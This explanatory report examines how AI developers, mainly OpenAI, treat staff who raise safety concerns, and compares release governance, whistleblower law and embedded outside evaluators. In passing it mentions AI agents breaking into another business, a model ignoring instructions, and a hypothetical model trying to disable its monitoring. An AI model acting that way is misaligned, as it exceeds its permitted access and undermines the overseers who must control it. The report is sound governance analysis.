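In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argue that the harm goes well beyond three lost jobs. If conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, they write, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Wang warned remaining staff that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups, they "could be next, without being told why."

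This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. An employee who believes that the three people did leak secrets has little to fear from reporting an ordinary concern, but one who has heard only rumors can't tell which of her own conversations would count as a violation. If she needs to ask METR whether a strange test result matters, she may first ask for written permission, which could take a week, or she may not ask at all, in which case there will be no record of her question.

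The company can reduce that fear by publishing clear rules, which the three requested. They also asked it to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Employers don't usually fire people and then endorse their advice. The memo is consistent with the dispute really being about information, but also with OpenAI agreeing because that was the easiest way to calm the staff.

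Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut off METR. That does not seem to have happened. In mid-November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors can tell OpenAI's leaders about a danger, but they can't replace an employee who notices it first and is willing to mention it.

There is less evidence that colleagues are afraid than either side implies. It comes mainly from people who had just lost their jobs and were in touch with friends inside, so they were likely to hear about fear but also had reason to emphasize it. An AI developer could learn more by surveying its whole staff, as the NRC did. It could ask them anonymously every few months whether they felt safe raising concerns, and publish the answers. A sharp fall after October 1 in the share who felt safe would support the three, while a steady share would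 suggest that most colleagues accepted the company's explanation or had never felt free to speak.

### Dissent that the companies tolerated

AI developers have let employees say things in public that most large companies would not allow. On September 10, 2026, while still at OpenAI, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote the next day, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and said he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang warned that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding toward AI that improves itself.

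Korbak lost his job about three weeks later, but his post is still evidence, because he had no obvious reason to flatter his employer in a message criticizing it. In the letter they wrote after their dismissal, the three also said that staff had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly, and had been encouraged to consult independent safety organizations. OpenAI may well have tolerated opinions while punishing what it saw as careless handling of information. But a safety researcher often has to share some information to make an opinion convincing. A researcher can safely post "I think this model is dangerous", but people can easily ignore it, and the test results that would persuade them may be confidential.

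After the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them worked at OpenAI and that Wang had coined the term "pacing". Two years earlier, the four people who signed *A Right to Warn* while working at OpenAI all did so anonymously.

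Signing a petition is much less risky than objecting alone. If a company were willing to fire four people over an issue, someone who objected with three colleagues would have reason to expect dismissal, but each of 394 signers would face about a 1% chance. A petition can therefore show that many employees share a worry, but not that any of them would feel safe raising it alone. It also can't replace a staff survey, because employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never seen it.

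Objections that changed a release are harder to find. OpenAI canceled its Astra 6.1 model in September 2026 because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions, but The Straits Times does not attribute the decision to objections from staff. According to the House members' letter, OpenAI has also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, which is close to what the petition's signers asked for. But the company's agents had just broken into another business, and that might have been enough to persuade it to pause without the petition.

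In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop work on Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyze drone footage, and some resigned. They objected more to how the product would be used than to a fault in it. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract.

Several objectors have done well, mostly at other organizations. Leike moved to a senior research job at Anthropic, and Gebru founded her own research institute. Promotions within the same company would be better evidence of how it treats objectors, but outsiders can rarely identify them because companies don't announce that a new research director once delayed a launch. Colleagues would know, and such a promotion might encourage them more than a statement that nobody gets fired for speaking up.

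### Why these cases give no rate

OpenAI has fired at least five people in these disputes who had raised safety or security concerns: Aschenbrenner, the executive dismissed in January 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The dismissal rate is unknown because nobody outside the company knows how many people objected. Five dismissals would be a rate of 10% if 50 people had raised comparable concerns since 2024, about 1.3% if the 394 petition signers were the right group to count, and 0.25% if there were 2,000 objectors.

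The count of five dismissals is also uncertain. OpenAI says it dismissed each person for some other reason, and if that is true in every case, none of the dismissals was retaliation. But the count leaves out the milder treatment that surveys find most often, and some people may have suffered worse and said nothing. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms gave former employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so the early record in particular probably misses cases.

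Most of the cases come from OpenAI, but that doesn't establish that it treats objectors worse than its rivals do. It may have more employees who object, more former employees who talk, or more reporters covering it. A developer with no public disputes could have excellent managers, or it could have staff who are afraid to speak up, as some of Edmondson's hospital units did.

The cases also involve people in different positions, so an average across them would not describe any of them well. Wang and Korbak were closer to Omar than to Ruth, because finding problems was their job. Gebru was defending a research paper, the January executive opposed a product, and Coxon left over the industry's direction.

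A company could estimate the rate from its own records by matching everyone who had raised a serious concern in writing with a colleague of similar rank and past performance who hadn't, then comparing what happened to the two groups over the next year. If 8% of ordinary staff and 12% of objectors lost their jobs or left each year, the company would need about 880 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few developers have that many objectors, so most would have to pool their records with others or collect them for years. Reviews and raises would be quicker to study, because everyone gets a rating and very few people get fired.

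## The authority and protection of safety staff in AI developers

Omar can keep a pump from shipping by withholding his signature. If he moved to an AI developer to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, he would probably find that he could advise against releasing a model but couldn't prevent it. He would have one advantage over Ruth, because California's AI law gives special protection to people in jobs like his and leaves out most of the engineers who build the models.

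### From test results to a release

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The details vary, but the work before a release usually goes something like this:

1. While the model is still in training, Omar's team tests early versions for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, breaking into computers or speeding up AI research.
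2. The team compares the results with thresholds in the company's framework.
3. If the model may have reached a threshold, engineers add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and Omar's team tries to get past them.
4. Outside groups may run their own tests. For GPT-5, these covered deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*.
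5. Omar's team writes up what it found and what it still doesn't know, and someone more senior decides whether to release the model.

A decision about release can come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the danger arose much earlier in development. If Omar has a say only over releases, the company can run an unfinished model internally for days without his agreement.

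The frameworks that four developers published in 2025 differed in how clearly they identified who decides.

| Developer | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | The chief executive, or someone he appoints | The board |
| Anthropic | Staff who answer to a "responsible scaling officer" | The chief executive and that officer | No one named, though the board hears of the decision first |
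| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and responsibility councils | Governance bodies such as those councils | No one named |
| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | No one named | No one named |

OpenAI's chief executive could therefore release a model against the advisory group's recommendation. But when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. This is the clearest veto at any of the four developers, but the directors who hold it may be neither independent nor close to the work. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the restructuring, nine of the 11 directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI also sit on the board of the business. The site also cites a coalition that doubts a few part-time directors can do the committee's job.

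At Anthropic the responsible scaling officer shares the decision, so the post is closer to Omar's old gate. In 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He has the rank that made risk officers effective in banks, but he also helps lead the research he would have to slow down.

These documents change often. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short.

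### What a score for a document can reveal

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by adopting one another's practices.

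The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing practices would have earned 75% and the median company scored 20%. Anthropic got 75% for having an executive risk officer, and only three others mentioned anything similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. Such wording makes it hard for an employee who wants to delay a model to argue that the company has broken a commitment.

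Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they commit to in writing, and that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Boeing, for example, had a reporting program and an ombudsperson when an expert panel found that some of its employees were afraid to report concerns. A scorer can give a company full marks for banning retaliation without knowing whether anyone has tested the ban. A low score is also hard to interpret, since a company with a vague framework might have a chief executive who listens to its safety staff every week.

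To learn more, a researcher would need data that companies don't publish, such as how often safety staff recommended a delay, how often they got one, and how their next performance reviews went.

### OpenAI's reorganized safety teams

Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team had promoted the company's stated mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits everyone. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", and OpenAI called the change a routine reorganization. Because the team's role was to promote the mission, closing it probably removed some internal advocates rather than a check on releases.

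The Preparedness team's work was closer to Omar's job, because it assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI closed the team at the end of July as part of streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

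Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. *OpenAI Report Card* dates the change to just before the Hugging Face breach, but the Financial Times dates it to weeks afterward. If the newspaper is right, the reorganization can't explain why OpenAI missed the breach.

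Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* argues that spreading safety staff through OpenAI could help them spot trouble sooner, because they would work beside the people building the model. Much the same argument applies to involving any reviewer early.

But separate owners can miss a danger that only shows up when someone combines their findings. Suppose a company will accept at most a 5% chance that a new model causes a serious incident in its first year. The leaders for biology, hacking and self-improvement each estimate a 2% chance in their own area, and each approves the release. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious incident is about 5.9%, which is over the company's limit. Someone in Jain's position would see all three estimates and could combine them, if she had time and could hold up the release.

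Spreading safety researchers across product teams weakens their independence if the managers of those teams decide their pay. A developer could try to keep them both independent and close to the work by seating them with the builders while someone outside the product teams sets their pay and can take their objections to top leadership. NASA's technical authorities work roughly like this.

OpenAI has also lost senior safety and ethics staff. Johannes Heidecke, who led its Safety Systems team, announced in July that he was leaving, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Tom's Guide cautions that people leave for many reasons, so these departures are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. But Heidecke's and Bakalar's successors will need time to build the same standing with executives.

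### Where employees can take a concern

OpenAI employees who think a release decision is wrong, or who see something worrying while training a model, can report it internally. According to the company's summary of its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), they can go to a manager, human resources, compliance or legal staff, or report anonymously on a 24-hour "Integrity Line". The policy bans retaliation and recognizes employees' right to go to government agencies. It still forbids them to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

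The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, warns in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that the policy's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding and that lawyers might be able to keep an investigation's findings out of court. AIWI also finds it unclear how separate the process is from executives and their legal and personnel staff.

OpenAI's security team helps handle reports of possible violations. It also reportedly questioned Korbak, Balesni and Wang before OpenAI fired them. An employee who has followed that dispute might hesitate to file a report that could reach the people who investigate leaks, even if they would treat it fairly.

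OpenAI's summary also covers who handles possible breaches of law or policy, but not who settles an honest disagreement about whether a model is safe. To get such a disagreement settled, Omar would need a process like the one available to engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which includes a named decision-maker, a target date and an appeal.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff anonymously tell the responsible scaling officer that the company might be breaking its own safety rules, and let complaints about that officer go to the board. This process suits an employee reporting that someone skipped a required test, but is less useful to one who thinks the required tests are too weak, because then nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns. According to AIWI, Anthropic began removing such clauses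 from its standard severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce old ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, has scored them on whether they publicly state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety whistleblowing. In the January 2026 edition of its grades, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got zero. A zero means that a company had published no such assurance. It doesn't show whether the company's contracts restrict whistleblowing. At that point OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had promised to publish its own.

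Google DeepMind's published policy is less complete than OpenAI's, but one case there is encouraging. Neel Nanda was working at DeepMind when he signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* under his own name in 2024, and he was still leading a research team there when AIWI described his career. But he was criticizing the whole industry, which is safer than trying to stop his own employer's next release.

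### What the law protects

Two AI laws and one American bill deal directly with people who report dangers.

| | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside who can act |
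| EU AI Act, whistleblower rules applying from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of the act | The company or public authorities, and the press in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | People who work for AI companies | A "substantial and specific" danger, security weaknesses or lawbreaking | Government officials, or people inside the company |

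SB 53 would cover Omar but probably not Ruth. If she notices while training a model that it has tried to disable its monitoring, she may know more about the danger than he does, but assessing such dangers isn't her job. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards.

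SB 53 also limits protection by the size of the danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law protects safety warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If Omar believed a model was about to help criminals shut down a hospital network at a cost of $300 million, his warning could go unprotected even if he were certain of the danger.

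SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with senior officers and directors at least quarterly. Many internal channels lack these features. OpenAI published its revised policy 11 days after the law took effect.

In Europe, the AI Act extends the protections of a 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. Once an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The act also requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger can itself be a breach, and an employee who reports it can be protected. These protections may do little for an engineer who works in San Francisco for an American company.

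A hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) shows the remaining gap. A company's tests find that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires her. Before SB 53 passed, it was doubtful that she would have had any legal recourse, because it was unclear whether the company had done anything illegal. The case involves tens of millions of dollars in damage, which would not be enough on its own to meet SB 53's threshold.

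A federal bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, with support from both parties, would protect AI company employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights or force such disputes into private arbitration.

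The bill has not become law. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had not finished the defense bill as of early December.

Companies reasonably worry that employees could use such a law as an excuse to give secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold answer that the bill protects only disclosures made within the company or to suitable officials, and would probably not cover highly speculative fears. It therefore would not protect someone who talked to a journalist or to an independent group such as METR. The bill as written might not have helped Korbak and Balesni, whose dispute with OpenAI was over contact with outside safety organizations.

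### Outsiders inside the companies

In 2026 AI developers began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every leading developer do so, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. By October, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

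In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's willingness to publish this suggests that it was not just trying to please Anthropic.

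A developer that hosts outside reviewers can still withhold much of their evidence from the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made cuts, but readers can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

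Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected the comparison with bank supervisors. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. He also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can end its access at any time. The November review weakens the charge that METR can't disagree with Anthropic, but the point about access stands, because a bank can't end its regulator's access.

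Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four narrower agreements on November 16. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve its staff, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, including those that the public can't see.

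Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules reduce leaks and keep rumors out of reports, but they also mean that an unapproved employee can't quietly tell Apollo what they saw. Someone with a concern would do better to use the anonymous line or go to the attorney general.

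OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and welcomes the program, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Both the praise and the criticism are fair, because OpenAI has given outsiders access that few technology companies would, but less than it said it would.

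Another of OpenAI's conditions is that it gets time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also lets the company say the flaw has been fixed when the public first hears of it.

Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which private information it could disclose.

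Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Reuters reported in December that the companies have until December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A company could therefore choose its auditor before it knows the standards. Requiring a safety team also may not reduce risk by itself. When the Dodd-Frank rules required banks to appoint risk officers, the requirement had no detectable effect on risk near the size thresholds. A new safety team will matter more if it has the power to delay a release.

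### What carries over from aviation and banking

The earlier findings about fear, softened warnings and pay should also apply to AI developers, since their staff have managers and deadlines too. Some of the remedies may not carry over as well.

Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a company loses a lot by driving one away. That scarcity gives Omar more bargaining power than a junior copilot has, but it also makes it easy for him to quit, as Jan Leike did. A company whose critics keep leaving may end up with a safety team that agrees with its executives. The small pool of experts also affects outside checks. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

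Many people join AI developers because they think powerful AI could be dangerous and want careful people to build it. They may notice risks that others would overlook, but they may also accept a risky release because they fear that a less careful competitor will get ahead. An airline captain has no reason to make this argument. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lead companies to lower their standards together.

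Owning shares in the company can discourage safety staff from objecting. Suppose Omar, who works on safety at an AI developer, owns $5 million of its shares. A two-month delay would lower their value by 2%, costing him $100,000, and a disaster would halve it, costing him $2.5 million. If the delay would prevent the disaster, objecting benefits him financially only when the chance of disaster is above 4%. But if the harm to outsiders would be nine times the company's loss, the delay would be worthwhile for everyone as a whole above 0.4%. Reviewers in other industries are usually given a salary that doesn't depend on shipping, but this won't help much if Omar earns far more from his shares. A company could instead pay its safety staff entirely in cash or make them wait years to sell their shares, though both would make it harder to recruit them.

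Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to sharing safety concerns among AI developers than in aviation, where pilots' reports reach competing airlines with the names removed. The evidence Anthropic withheld from METR's report may be exactly what safety staff at other developers would need to recognize the same problem. A trusted third party could warn them of the danger without revealing the method, but the two can be hard to separate in AI research. For example, competitors who are warned about a training technique that hides a model's reasoning also learn that the technique works.

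The evidence about risk is also much less settled for AI than it was for Berg's bank or the space shuttle. The bank could count defaults, and the shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger accident. AI developers have little experience with the disasters that worry them most. None of the twelve frameworks reached 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. METR and Anthropic saw much of the same private evidence but still disagreed about whether the July models might have crossed a threshold.

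In such cases the outcome may depend on who has to prove what, as it did on the night before Challenger's launch. A company can decide this in advance by committing to treat an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking, so it moved parts of the testing into more isolated environments.
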